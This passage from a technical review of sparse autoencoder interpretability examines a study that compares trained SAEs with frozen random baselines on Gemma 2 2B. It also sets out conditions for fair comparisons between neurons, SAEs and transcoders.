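Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

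- In the frozen decoder, every feature writes in a fixed random direction.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature is random and fixed, and only its threshold and output direction can change.

These are the results for the residual stream in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features per token. The last column is the RAVEL editing test:

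| | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

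The second conclusion is sound, but "match" is too strong. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across three layers in two models, with three random seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a concept's direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski sometimes use 0.6 as the cutoff for counting a feature as a copy of a neuron. The encoder can also learn freely. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of interpretability, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

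The RAVEL results for layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B are weak evidence about anything outside that layer. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets 0.5. Every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which mostly shows that none of them could make the edit.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data, where the true features are known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well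 while missing nearly all the rare features.

Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or claim that the same gaps would appear with them. Predicting an MLP's output from its input is harder than copying a vector, so random features might do worse at it.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to test methods at the same site in the model. A "neurons" baseline, for example, is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify whether they used MLP activations or MLP output coordinates.

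The methods also need the same L0, and the count has to include everything that carries information. A skip connection adds nothing to L0 but can carry much of the information, and a cross-layer feature counts once however many layers it writes to. If one method gets a correction or trains on KL divergence, the other should too. Training data can matter as much. The SNMF groups that beat public SAEs at steering came from sentences written about the concepts in the test.

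Graphs and circuits need the same attribution method to be comparable, since switching to RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features for subject-verb agreement. Matching the method exactly may be impossible, because RelP needs its half rule for gated neurons but not for transcoder features. Comparing the attribution estimates with direct interventions on each kind of unit would show whether the half rule favours one of them.

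A neuron baseline should keep the top k activations and separate them by sign, as Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend, with k around 64. A random baseline shows how much of its score a method would get without learning. Korznikov and colleagues advise training all three of their frozen versions on the same data as the new method and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so training all three is practical for a single layer but would take a lot of compute for a large cross-layer transcoder. Comparisons need several seeds because many of the disputed differences are only a few hundredths.

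None of the comparisons between neurons and dictionaries described here meets all these conditions. Ye and colleagues included a random model but did not match L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski matched L0 but gave only the neurons a correction. Adding the same correction to a public transcoder, with the same loss and text, would take little training and would directly test whether neurons are the more faithful replacement.
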